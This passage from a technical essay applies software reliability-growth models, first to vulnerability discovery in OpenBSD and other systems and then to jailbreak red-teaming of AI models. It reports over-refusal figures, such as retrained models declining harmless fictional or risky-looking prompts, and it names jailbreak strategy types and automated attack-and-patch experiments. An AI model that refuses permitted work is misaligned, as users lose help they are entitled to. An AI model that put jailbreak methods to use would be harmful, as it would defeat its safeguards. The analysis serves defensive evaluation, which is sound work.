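The logarithmic model predicted best, so Ozment's main estimate was that people had found 58.4% of the vulnerabilities in OpenBSD 2.2. This figure is hard to interpret because the logarithmic model has no finite total of vulnerabilities. Ozment leaves the share undefined for the Littlewood–Verrall model for that same reason. The three models agree closely that the current rate is about one discovery a month.

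A Laplace test on the same 68 vulnerabilities could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, but that doesn't show the rate was constant. The rate fell by about half in the fitted curves, and with so few vulnerabilities, a test at the 95% confidence level would miss a decline of that size more than half the time. Ozment called his results inconclusive.

### What counts as one vulnerability

Ozment counted 79 flaws in OpenBSD when treating each one separately, and 68 after merging related ones. Some were related because groups that maintain software included in OpenBSD, such as the mail program sendmail, sometimes fixed several secret flaws in a single update. People who find one flaw also tend to look for similar ones nearby, and may report several within days.

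Merging removed only 11 entries, but it raised the median gap between discoveries from 7 to 13.5 days. The models assume that discoveries are independent, which isn't true when one find sets off a run of others. Ozment preferred the merged set because each entry represents a separate act of discovery. His preference seems right in principle, though he admitted that filtering data is always suspect, whatever the theory behind it.

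Counting related flaws separately gave a set of 79, which showed a clearer decline than the merged set because all 11 extra entries date from the first three years. But no model could predict the larger set acceptably, so only an analyst who merges related flaws gets a usable estimate, which is that 58% of the flaws are gone.

An earlier, shorter study showed how unreliable such totals are. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment analyzed the first 30 months of the OpenBSD 2.2 record, which then held 39 vulnerabilities. Two models fitted acceptably. One gave an eventual total of about 50, and the other gave 43, with a 95% confidence interval of 39 to 57. The 54-month study counted 68. Its use of more databases explains some of the increase, but 15 of the 68 date from 2001 and 2002 alone, which is more than either model had predicted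 for all future discoveries (11 and 4, respectively).

### Does finding flaws use them up?

Eric Rescorla, a security consultant, started this line of work by asking whether hunting for vulnerabilities does any good. Publishing a fix tells attackers about the flaw, and many users take months to install it. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, reasons that disclosure reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

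*p*(*C*ₛ + *C*ₚ) > *C*ₚ.

Here *p* is the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw, *C*ₛ is the cost of attacks while it is secret, and *C*ₚ is the cost of attacks once it is public. If secret attacks cost a tenth as much as public ones, *p* must exceed 91%. But if there are so many flaws that fixing them hardly reduces the number, an attacker is unlikely to find that particular one, so *p* is close to zero.

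Rescorla therefore looked for signs of depletion in a public database. He fitted a straight line and the Goel–Okumoto curve to the discovery rates for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no significant decline in any of them. He also grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the software. Of the four years he examined, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all 1,391 vulnerabilities, which he says exaggerates depletion, gave a half-life of about two and a half years. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant discovery rate, though this does not show that the rate was constant.

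Ozment and Schechter replied in 2006 in *Milk or Wine* with seven and a half years of data on OpenBSD 2.3. Of 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already in the code at the start. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, and the decline was statistically significant by the end of the sixth year. Only the logarithmic model passed their tests, and it estimated that 67.6% of the older flaws had been found. Improvement was slow, as half of the older flaws that people found had survived for at least 2.6 years.

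Ozment and Schechter blamed Rescorla's failure to find a decline on his database, which did not reliably record when a flaw had entered a program. This can't be the whole explanation, because that error should have made a decline easier to find. People who report a flaw often check only recent versions, so old versions appear to run out of flaws sooner than they do. Ozment and Schechter's longer record and choice of software may matter more. They picked OpenBSD because its developers were unusually concerned with security, so its improvement is weak evidence about other systems.

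The rate of vulnerability discovery in OpenBSD seems to have kept falling. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues collected 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities over 22 years. Compared with the earlier count of 140, this implies a fall from about 19 a year to between 8 and 9, although the two teams used different collection methods. Shi and colleagues conclude that the number of remaining vulnerabilities is decreasing in both OpenBSD and the Firefox browser, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

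Rescorla also assumed that every remaining flaw was equally likely to be the next one found. Ozment found evidence against this in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Of the 182 vulnerabilities with a credited finder, 14 had two or three independent finders, all before Microsoft released a patch. Such rediscoveries would be rare in a huge pool of equally obscure flaws, and are easier to explain if some flaws are much easier to find than others.

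### Search effort and remaining supply

None of these studies measured how hard people were looking. The expected number of discoveries is

discoveries per month = hours of search per month × Σ φᵢ,

where φᵢ is the chance of finding flaw *i* in an hour of search, and the sum covers the flaws that remain. A record of dates shows only the product of the two factors.

Suppose each flaw in a program has one chance in 20,000 of turning up in an hour of search.

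| Flaws left | Hours of search per month | Discoveries per month | Discoveries per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 200 | 500 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 500 | 2.5 | 5 |

The monthly count stays the same if the supply of vulnerabilities halves while search effort doubles. If the supply stays at 200 but half the searchers lose interest, the count halves and the program appears to be improving.

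If people spend more hours searching as flaws run out, the discovery rate can stay constant until few are left. Suppose a program starts with 200 flaws and searchers find ten a month. To keep that pace, they would need twice the hours after ten months and four times the hours after fifteen. A model fitted only to the discovery dates would show no improvement, even with ten flaws left.

In OpenBSD, the fall from 58 reports to 28 means that flaws became about twice as hard to find if search effort was constant, four times as hard if effort doubled, and no harder if it halved. Ozment thought that many more people were searching in 2002 than in 1997, which would make his estimates too pessimistic. That is plausible, and 61% of OpenBSD's code in 2005 was unchanged since the first version that the later study covered, so searchers had no obvious reason to abandon it, but nobody counted how many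 people were searching. Rescorla had the same problem because his only measure of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which he was trying to explain.

The encryption library OpenSSL shows how much the discovery rate can depend on effort. After the discovery of a serious flaw called Heartbleed in 2014, developers worked on the project much more. By the end of 2016, they were making three times as many changes a month and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Judged by its discovery rate alone, the library would have seemed to be getting worse.

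Counting people only partly accounts for search effort. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla and Apache Tomcat changed in proportion to the number of fixes. Fixes per person therefore stayed steady, with no sign that flaws were running out. However, the people who commit fixes may not be the ones who search for flaws, and a project that receives more reports will assign more people to them.

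### The Alhazmi–Malaiya curve

Omar Alhazmi and Yashwant Malaiya, of Colorado State University, tried to build changing attention into the model itself. Alhazmi and Malaiya, in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*, assume that the number of vulnerabilities found so far, Ω, grows at the rate

dΩ/d*t* = *A*Ω(*B* − Ω).

*B* is the number that people will eventually find, and *A* is a constant. The factor *B* − Ω shrinks as the supply runs down. The factor Ω grows, and stands in for the attention that a product attracts as it gains users. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

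Ω(*t*) = *B*/(*BC*e^(−*ABt*) + 1),

where *C* is set by the starting point. Discovery begins slowly, is fastest when people have found half of *B*, and then tails off.

When searchers find few vulnerabilities in the first few months after a release, it may be only because they have not yet learned the system. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) studied this early "honeymoon", the period from a version's release to the disclosure of its fourth vulnerability.

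The curve accounts for both attention and the number of flaws left to find, but it cannot separate their effects because both factors depend only on the number already found. Alhazmi and Malaiya attribute the final levelling-off to reduced attention as well as to a smaller pool of flaws. For Windows 95, the estimate of *B* was 49, and people had found 50. Few people still used Windows 95 by then, so there may have been more flaws that people had lost interest in finding.

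When 88 vulnerabilities were known in Windows XP, the S-curve gave an eventual total of about 108, and the Goel–Okumoto curve gave 5,629. Both curves passed the test of fit because discoveries had so far followed nearly a straight line. The Goel–Okumoto total was also almost identical for Windows 95 and Red Hat Linux 6.2, which suggests that the data barely constrained it.

In *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2007), Ozment argued that most work on these models was theoretically unsound. Researchers often reported how well a curve fitted past data without testing its predictions. Some pooled successive versions of a web server, so new flaws entered the data as old ones left. Few checked whether discoveries were independent. Alhazmi and Malaiya proposed a model that used the number of users to represent search effort, but Ozment saw no evidence that vulnerability hunters are a fixed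 share of users, and he noted that they may prefer whatever software is in the news. He thought a model could at best describe discovery under the search conditions of its own period, and that nobody should rely on it once those conditions change.

### Putting effort into the model

A better approach is to record the effort and include it as a covariate, a measured variable that helps explain the discovery rate. Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues did this in *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation*, using a practice website deliberately built with flaws. They searched it in eight sessions of about five hours and found 43 vulnerabilities, using an automated scanner, a tool for intercepting web traffic, and manual inspection.

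Their model gives each undiscovered vulnerability a chance of turning up in session *i* of

1 − (1 − *h*ᵢ)^*g*, where *g* = exp(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + β₃*x*₃).

Here *h*ᵢ is a baseline chance, the *x*'s are the times spent on the three activities, and the β's measure how much each activity helps. If *h*ᵢ is 10% and the effort raises *g* to 2, the chance becomes 19%. Oddly, *g* equals 1 when no time is spent on any activity, so the model predicts discoveries even without a search.

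Sorrentino and colleagues fitted the model to seven sessions and predicted the total number of vulnerabilities found by the end of the eighth. A version with five parameters missed by about 0.3 vulnerabilities. The Alhazmi–Malaiya curve missed by 2.4 when each session was counted as five hours, and by 1.3 with the recorded activity times. This result is encouraging, but it is a single prediction, and another of the eight versions they tried missed by 3.0.

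The measure of effort is a bigger problem. The recorded times add up to only 43 minutes out of roughly 40 hours. For manual inspection, the testers timed themselves retracing the steps to a vulnerability they had already found. Fruitless searching therefore seems to be mostly missing from the data, and sessions with more discoveries will tend to show more effort simply because each discovery adds recorded time. To separate effort from the supply of vulnerabilities, testers would have to log the hours in which they found nothing. AISI's search times for AI safeguards are closer to what is needed, because they measure how long experts worked before they succeeded.

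### New methods of search

Even a perfect log of hours would not be enough if the searchers changed their methods, because a flaw's size depends on how people look for it. A new technique can make obscure flaws easy to find. Ozment compares the discovery of a new class of vulnerability to a widening of the operational profile. For example, people published 22 vulnerabilities in graphics libraries between August and October 2004, after attention turned to how software processes image files.

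Suppose reviewers find each of 20 flaws in a program at a rate of once per 10,000 hours, and each of 500 others at a rate of once per 10 million hours. At first they find a flaw about every 490 hours. Once they have removed the 20 easier flaws, the average wait rises to 20,000 hours, and the program seems almost free of flaws. A new tool that finds each of the other 500 at a rate of once per 10,000 hours would then find one every 20 hours. The reviewers could not have predicted this from their record, because those 500 flaws had contributed only about 2% of the original discovery rate.

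AI tools are changing how people search for vulnerabilities. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its Codex Security tool had independently identified vulnerable code patterns matching four of six flaws that the maintainers of dnsmasq, a widely used networking program, later fixed in one release. This overlap suggests the tool was finding some of the same flaws as other searchers, but it does not test an old forecast of how many flaws dnsmasq contained.

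OpenBSD is a better baseline for such a test. Extending Ozment and Schechter's logarithmic curve to 2026 gives three to four discoveries a year among the flaws that were already present in 1998. If AI tools did ten years' worth of the old kind of searching in one year, the curve would predict about 31, so a burst of thirty old flaws would be consistent with the 2006 forecast after adjusting for effort. If the tools found several hundred, they would either have done far more searching than that or be able to find flaws that earlier searchers had almost no chance of finding.

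## What counts as a fault and a fix in an AI model

A flaw in OpenBSD is a mistake in particular lines of code, so people can debate whether two reports concern the same lines. A neural network's behavior comes instead from billions of numbers that training adjusts together. A developer who wants to stop a jailbreak retrains the network or puts a filter around it, usually without learning which numbers were responsible. Models such as Jelinski–Moranda still include a number of faults, *N*, so anyone who applies one to a neural network has to decide what counts as a fault.

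The smallest thing that could count as a fault is a single prompt. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and fragments of words) has about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens. That number is finite but far too large for anyone to test them all, and blocking one prompt achieves very little if a slight rewording causes the same failure.

A fault could be a family of prompts that share a strategy. This is closer to what testers usually mean by a jailbreak, but the analyst decides which prompts belong to the same family. A fault could also be something missing from training. If developers used only English examples to teach a model to refuse, that one gap might explain failures in fifty other languages. They would know the failures shared a cause only if retraining in a few of those languages also fixed the rest.

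Or the fault could be a region of inputs that a classifier wrongly lets through. Many systems have both a classifier and a model trained to refuse, and a jailbreak has to get past both. Repairing either one stops the jailbreak, so it is hard to say which contains the fault.

### Twelve reports

Suppose testers attack a chatbot for 24 hours and find a working jailbreak every two hours. The company blocks each exact prompt as soon as testers report it. The table shows the hour of each report by attack strategy and forbidden topic.

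| | Weapons | Fraud | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 2, 10, 24 | 6 | 18 |
| Translation | 12 | 4, 20 | – |
| Long conversation | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Encoded text | 16 | – | – |

An analyst can count these as twelve faults, nine or four. If a single round of retraining later stops all twelve jailbreaks, somebody who counts one fault per fix will say there was only ever one. Fitting the Jelinski–Moranda model to the first report in each group, and discarding later ones as duplicates, gives these estimates:

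| Each fault is | Faults found | Estimated total | Estimated new faults per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| a prompt | 12 | no limit | 0.50 |
| a strategy used on one topic | 9 | 13 | 0.18 |
| a strategy | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| whatever one retraining fixes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The same day of testing can therefore show either an endless supply of faults or none left, depending on how the testers' successes are grouped. The testers were still succeeding every two hours at the end. Counting every success gives the correct failure rate of 0.5 per hour, so grouping matters only for estimating how many faults remain.

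The number of faults found also depends on the search method. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested one open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, using several methods with the same query budget. Experts testing manually found 12 vulnerabilities, a set of attack templates found 18, and the automated method found 47. The automated search favored prompts that differed from one another, so it was partly designed to produce many distinct findings. Its 47 findings fall into six broad categories, so the count would be six if each category were treated as one fault.

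### Whether the kinds of failure run out

Even if there are too many prompts to count, there may be only a modest number of kinds of failure. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) makes the most explicit case for this. It distinguishes failure events, the categories researchers sort them into, the underlying modes those categories are meant to capture, and the interventions that fix them. One intervention often covers several categories. For example, letting a model run Python code can fix mistakes in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting and dates.

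Their central claim is that the number of named failure modes seen after *T* failures is at most

*A* + *σ* ln *T*,

up to some ceiling set by the task. Here *A* and *σ* are constants for a given deployment. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as an empirical postulate and say plainly that it is not a theorem. The evidence consists of three published collections of errors. The main one, ErrorAtlas, has 17 categories for roughly 10,000 failures, and setting *A* to zero gives *σ* = 17/ln(10,000) = 1.85. The other two, on programming and mathematics, give values between about 0.9 and 1.6.

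A single count of failure modes is not enough to determine how their number grows as failures accumulate. The number of different words in a text grows roughly as a power of the text's length, with an exponent between 0.4 and 0.6. If failure modes grew in a similar way, as the square root of the number of failures, the curve could also pass through 17 modes at 10,000 failures. After 100 million failures, the logarithmic curve would reach 34 modes and the square-root curve 1,700. Going from 17 modes to 22 would take about 15 times as many failures on the logarithmic curve, but only 1.7 times as many on the square-root curve.

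The mathematics collection seems to fit the logarithm better. It has 15 to 20 categories for about 300,000 failures, where the logarithm would predict 23 and the other curve 93. But it covers a different subject, and other researchers chose its labels. People who draw up such lists also tend to stop while the list is short enough to read, which would keep the number of categories near 20 however many failures they looked at. Arbuzov and colleagues accept that the number of categories depends on how finely researchers divide them. They also propose the right test, which is to take larger and larger samples of failures from one fixed deployment and plot the number of modes found. They knew of no such published plot for any collection of language-model errors.

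They expect a finite catalogue only where the users, tasks, tools and rules stay fixed, as in reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction. For open-ended use, they prove that if new failures keep appearing that no finite list of earlier fixes would cover, no finite list can guarantee a low error rate for every mode. This follows almost directly from the condition, and the proof does not show that the condition holds. They also point out that the uncovered modes might account for very few failures in ordinary use.

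That is somewhat reassuring for a company whose customers ask much the same things every day. It helps little against jailbreaks, because attackers deliberately look for unfamiliar inputs and can change their behavior while failures are still being catalogued. The collections behind the postulate record mistakes on tests, mostly in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and contain no comparable record of attempts to defeat safeguards.

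### What different patches do

Developers patch a model itself through refusal training, in which they show it harmful prompts paired with refusals. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse jailbreaks that another AI model had invented. They then tested it against five attack methods not used in the training. A score for how harmful and useful the answers were, from 0 to 1, fell by 43% on average. When they trained on examples from just one of the five methods, the score fell sharply for that method but by only 29% overall. So refusal training generalizes beyond its examples, and it generalizes further when the examples are varied.

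The retrained model refused none of 100 ordinary requests. But it answered only 44% of 250 harmless prompts designed to look risky, and only 8% of those set in games or fiction. The training had made it likely to refuse prompts with fictional settings, which appear in many jailbreaks but also in novelists' work. Its score on a general test of conversation also dropped, from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

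Safety-trained models vary a good deal in how often they refuse harmless prompts. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) compares several small models on that same set of 250 harmless prompts and on 200 harmful ones. Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts and 26.4% of the harmless ones, while a Llama 3 model refused 81.5% and 2.4%. The Llama model was much easier to use, but it let through about five times as large a share of the harmful prompts.

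An input classifier screens prompts before the main model reads them, and developers can retrain it without changing that model. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how quickly this can work. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, had a language model write 1,000 imitations of each, and retrained the classifier on the results. The attacks' average success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for variants the classifier had not seen. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly, partly because the researchers adjusted the classifier to keep them down. Filter rules based on text patterns also worked well on the original strategies, but much less well on the variants.

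These figures are impressive for six examples, but the researchers chose the variants in advance, and nobody then used knowledge of the retrained classifier's behavior to attack it.

An output classifier checks the reply, so it can catch a harmful answer whatever the prompt looked like. However, it delays the reply, because the system has to check text before the user sees it. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier built for a program that continues stories, to block any continuation in which a character gets hurt. It rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but readers noticed no loss of quality because the program could write another one. A person whose medical question resembles a dangerous request may have no equally good alternative to a blocked answer.

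Access limits, such as capping requests, suspending accounts or checking who users are, leave the model's weaknesses unchanged. If each attempt has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding, someone who makes 100 attempts a day has a 9.5% chance of a jailbreak each day, and a cap of ten attempts a day lowers this to 1%. Failures per day would fall by about 90% with no change in failures per attempt, so a growth model would show a large improvement if fitted to dates but none if fitted to attempts. The limits also restrict harmless users who need more than ten requests or cannot prove who they are.

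### Fix effectiveness

Engineers who work on the reliability of military equipment allow for imperfect repairs by defining fix effectiveness as the share of a fault's failure rate that a repair removes. If a fault caused 0.05 failures per hour before the repair and causes 0.01 afterwards, the effectiveness *d* is 0.8. *The Architecture of Errors* gives each intervention a similar weight, the fraction of a failure mode's errors that the intervention removes.

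Adding *d* to the Jelinski–Moranda model takes one line. With *N* equal faults of size φ, of which developers have patched *n* once each, the failure rate is

φ(*N* − *dn*) = 0.05 × (10 − 0.8 × 6) = 0.26 per hour

for ten faults of size 0.05 with six patched. Perfect repairs would have brought the rate down to 0.20. The difference grows as the work continues, and after one patch for each of the ten faults, the system would still fail once every ten hours.

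The figures from Peng and colleagues come close to measuring *d* directly. Against the same kind of attack, *d* is 0.996, which leaves 0.4% of the original success rate. Against variants, *d* is 0.936, which leaves 6.4%, or 16 times as much. The lower value is the better guide because an attacker who can switch to a variant will do so.

Even with a fixed set of attacks, *d* depends on how testers count success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates mix different measures, such as success on a single try and success on the best of many tries. Suppose a patch cuts the success rate per try from 5% to 1%. For an attacker with one try, the patch removes 80% of the successes. An attacker with 100 independent tries succeeds 99% of the time before the patch and 63% of the time after it, so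 the patch removes only 36%. Before-and-after figures are therefore comparable only if the harmful requests, the number of tries and the judge of success stay the same.

Fix effectiveness can also be negative. In one of the ten comparisons by Markasserithodi and colleagues, the harm score for translated prompts rose from 0.040 to 0.115 after training, which makes *d* about −1.9. The increase was unintended, and the score remained low. The researchers think the training slightly weakened the model's defenses in other languages.

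A repair's effectiveness, *d*, cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit. If a fault affected one request in a million and its patch made every request fail, *d* would be about minus a million. Littlewood and Strigini's warning that a bad fix can do unlimited harm therefore applies here too. The only way they could see to rule out such harm was to run the program for a long time without any failure caused by the fix. A developer who patches a safeguard every week never runs one version for that long.

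It is unclear how often patches to AI systems do this kind of damage. *Safin-1.5* (2026) describes a training method that collects new successful attacks in every round, partly to catch weaknesses that earlier updates introduced. In Ziegler and colleagues' story experiment, attacks that defeated the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, which suggests that the repairs had missed most of its remaining weaknesses rather than introduced them. *RvB* (2026) likewise reports that, in automated contests between an attacking and a defending system, later filters stopped old attacks better than earlier filters did. Replacing the whole model is riskier than retraining a filter, and *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that one release lost most of the robustness gained by the previous one.

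### People attacking in rounds

Several teams have run the whole loop under controlled conditions. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, paid people to write offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe. Each person could score up to five points, with two tries for each point. After every 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on everything collected so far. The average score was 4.56 in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

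A curve through these three scores would predict about 0.95 for a fourth round. In that round, the researchers changed the task. They showed people part of a conversation and asked for a reply that was offensive in context, and the average rose to 2.89, three times the prediction. The classifier had been judging messages on their own, so it could miss a remark that was harmless by itself. The first three rounds show reliability growth against people writing single messages, but a modeler could not have predicted the later rise from those scores.

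On the Wikipedia discussion comments used to build the original classifier, the repairs also lowered the share of flagged messages that were actually offensive, from 85% to 71%.

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people tried to fool models that judge whether a sentence follows from a given paragraph. For 20 rounds of 550 examples, one group attacked a model that the researchers retrained after each round, while another group attacked a model that never changed. The first group succeeded less and less often, while the second group's success rate stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the retraining, rather than boredom, caused the first group's decline.

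The experiment covered only ten paragraphs, a setting where the supply of faults should have been most likely to run out. After 20 rounds, the model had been trained on roughly 700 examples per paragraph and its improvement was levelling off. It reached 84.4% accuracy on a separate test written by experts, compared with 93.2% for people, so it made more than twice as many errors. On test sets using other texts, it performed about as well as it had before the retraining.

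Ziegler and colleagues measured search effort most clearly, by timing how long contractors took to make a classifier fail. Contractors using a purpose-built editing tool needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes after three rounds of attack and retraining. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. The researchers randomly assigned contractors to classifiers each day without telling them which version they had, so differences in the contractors' skill are unlikely to explain the increase.

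In growth-model terms, the failure rate when attackers used the tool fell by half, from 4.6 per hour to 2.3. This took nearly 19,000 additional training examples, about two thirds of them automatic paraphrases, which suggests that each example reduced the rate very little. Members of the research team, searching in their own way, could also find more blatant failures than the contractors did.

Three rounds of repair made a clear difference to attackers but no measurable difference in ordinary use. Among 2,447 injurious continuations in a random sample of story text, the original and final classifiers each missed two. With so few misses, the test could not have detected a halving of the miss rate.

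Microsoft used a "break-fix" cycle on the Phi-3 models before releasing them in 2024. A separate team attacked each candidate, and the developers added training data to address what it found. After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful responses on average to a set of prompts from the attacking team. This reduction is the weakest of these results as evidence about unknown faults, because the attacking team's findings had guided the training. Microsoft later found that a role-playing strategy spread over several turns still worked on Phi-3.5-MoE, a follow-up model, in all four languages it tested.

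### Models attacking in rounds

Most of the recent experiments use an AI model as the attacker, so researchers can easily repeat the same search before and after a patch. *ARES* (2026) reports one of the largest improvements. An automated search found vulnerabilities at a rate of 63.5% in the original system and 4.3% after one round of repair. The remaining failures mostly involved ambiguous requests where people might disagree about the right answer, and the researchers thought that eliminating these failures would make the model refuse far too much. If so, the failure rate has a floor that depends partly on which responses the developer counts as failures.

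A repair that works on one model may do much less for another. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) reports one round of finding and fixing faults in three models, followed by a repeat of the same attack. The attack's success rate fell by 24 to 66 percentage points on IBM's Granite and by 17 to 83 on Qwen, but by no more than three on Llama. Although the patch to Llama failed by that measure, the attacker needed two to four times as many queries to succeed, which is a substantial improvement in terms of search effort. A test that lets the attacker continue until it succeeds will tend to miss this kind of growth unless the testers record the number of queries.

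In the contests described in *RvB*, the defending system stopped none of the attacks at first and 45% by the last round, when more than half still succeeded.

The experiment by Markasserithodi and colleagues is the best recent one for judging reliability growth against unfamiliar attacks, because its five test methods never appeared in the main training. Over three cycles, the average harm score fell from 0.479 to 0.272, 0.162 and then 0.115, so the cycles removed 43%, 40% and 29% of the remaining harm. If every fault were the same size and each cycle involved the same amount of search, that percentage should stay constant. Littlewood's model of unequal faults predicts a declining percentage, but three cycles are too few to show that it applies here, and the attacking model may instead have run short of new attacks.

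All five test methods were already public, and the gains were uneven. After the first cycle, scores fell by 46% to 75% for three of the methods, but by only 20% to 28% for the one that rewrites its prompts in response to refusals. That method is the most similar to a determined person who reads each refusal and tries again.

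## Whether evidence carries over to the next release

In the experiments with repeated rounds of attack, researchers retrained one model or classifier and tested it again on much the same task. A new release of a commercial AI model changes far more, since the developer may train it on different data, make it more capable and put different safeguards around it. Growth models describe a single program that changes only when somebody fixes it, so before fitting a growth model to a series of releases, an analyst must decide how far the old release's record applies to the new one.

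### Fresh start, continuation or partial inheritance

The strictest approach is to count no evidence from earlier releases, as the UK nuclear industry does with any changed program. Similarly, under the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, past use counts as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical, according to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021). A developer who wants 95% confidence that a release fails less than 0.01 times per hour of attack would need about 300 hours of attack without a success, and another 300 for the next release. Salako and colleagues think it is reasonable to object that the rule is too harsh, since small changes rarely cause a large loss of reliability; a new AI model, however, is not a small change.

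At the other extreme, the analyst can treat the new release as a continuation of the old one. The release is then one more repair on the same reliability growth curve, and all the hours logged on the old release still count as evidence. If the old release failed 0.01 times an hour after patching, the forecast for the new one is 0.01 or slightly less before anybody has tested it.

Partial inheritance lies in between. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the new release is as good as the old one, at 0.01 failures an hour, and a 10% chance that it is as bad as an unpatched system, at 0.5. The expected rate is

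0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059 per hour.

The doubt accounts for 0.05 of this forecast, or about 85%. If the developer had spent longer patching the old release and halved its rate to 0.005, the forecast for the new release would only fall to 0.0545. Halving the doubt to 5% would lower it to 0.0345.

New testing can reduce the doubt quickly, but how quickly depends on how bad a bad release would be.

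| Hours of attack without a success | Expected rate if a bad release fails 0.5 times an hour | Expected rate if a bad release fails 0.05 times an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.059 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.0104 | 0.0128 |
| 50 | 0.0100 | 0.0106 |

A release that fails every two hours on average would almost certainly fail within ten, so ten hours without a failure nearly rule it out. They are much weaker evidence against a release that fails every twenty hours, so the milder problem then raises the forecast failure rate more than the severe one does. After those ten hours, the forecast is highest, at 0.014 failures an hour, if a bad release is assumed to fail about 0.11 times an hour. An analyst who assumes a much higher rate before testing may therefore be too optimistic afterwards.

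### A replacement thought to be better

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a general method for this problem. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a probability for every combination of old and new failure rates, which few assessors could justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the distribution consistent with those beliefs that gives the worst answer.

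In one example, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, and 90% confident that the new system is no worse than the old one. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, such as an emergency in a reactor. The two doubts may concern different possibilities, so in the worst case they add up to 11%. If the new system fails every time when either doubt is justified, its expected probability of failure is

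0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.001 = 0.111.

Once the new system has handled some demands without failing, it cannot be one that always fails. The calculation then assigns the doubtful 11% the failure probability that makes the expected probability of failure highest, as in the example of the release that fails 0.11 times an hour. After ten demands without failure, the assigned probability is about 0.096, and the worst-case expected probability of failure drops to 0.005.

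| Demands handled without failure | 90% confident that the new system is no worse | 99% confident | 90% confident, with a 50% chance that the old system never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.00036 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.000037 |

Testing the new system on a thousand demands brings its worst-case figure close to the limit the assessor set for the old one. But in the first two cases, no amount of testing can take it below 0.001. The assessor has said only that the old system is probably no worse than 0.001, so both systems might be exactly that bad. Testing can take the figure lower if the assessor can justify some probability that the old system never fails, because the new one might then never fail either.

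A fuller description of the old system lowers the limit but does not remove it. In another example, the assessor has a complete probability distribution for the old system's failure rate, with an average of about one failure per 1,000 demands, and is again 90% confident that the new system is no worse. The limit is then about one failure per 10,000 demands, and the old system had only a 10% chance of doing better than that.

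Littlewood and colleagues also found that assessors who are certain the new system is no worse than the old one will be too optimistic if they start with the old system's distribution and update it as the new one passes tests, even though this seems cautious. Suppose the old release was equally likely to fail 0.5 or 0.01 times an hour. If the new release has the same two possible rates, its expected rate after five hours without a failure is 0.049 failures an hour. But if the new release would fail 0.2 times an hour where the old one failed 0.5, it is more likely to get through the five hours, and the expected rate afterwards is 0.063. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, after 100,000 demands without a failure, this method gives about 9 failures per million demands, while the worst case is 26.

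The method needs a figure for the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one, but Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had stated one. They suggest 50% as a cautious value for ordinary bug fixes, since programmers improve a program more often than they harm it. Salako and colleagues describe a stronger argument for cases where engineers add an independent safety monitor to an unchanged system. The new system can then fail only on demands where the old one would also have failed, unless the addition causes an unexpected problem. A developer who adds an output classifier to an unchanged model could make the same argument, because the classifier only blocks replies and so cannot add harmful ones. The argument does not work for a retrained model, which may resist some old jailbreaks but be vulnerable to new ones.

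The original calculation also assumes the new system will face the same demands as the old one. The same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to an environment thought to be no harder. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused an inertial platform from Ariane 4 in the mistaken belief that the new rocket would be no harder on it. With a new AI model, both the system and its environment change, since people give more capable models new tasks and attackers adapt to new safeguards. One confidence figure then has to cover both changes.

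### What a new AI model inherits

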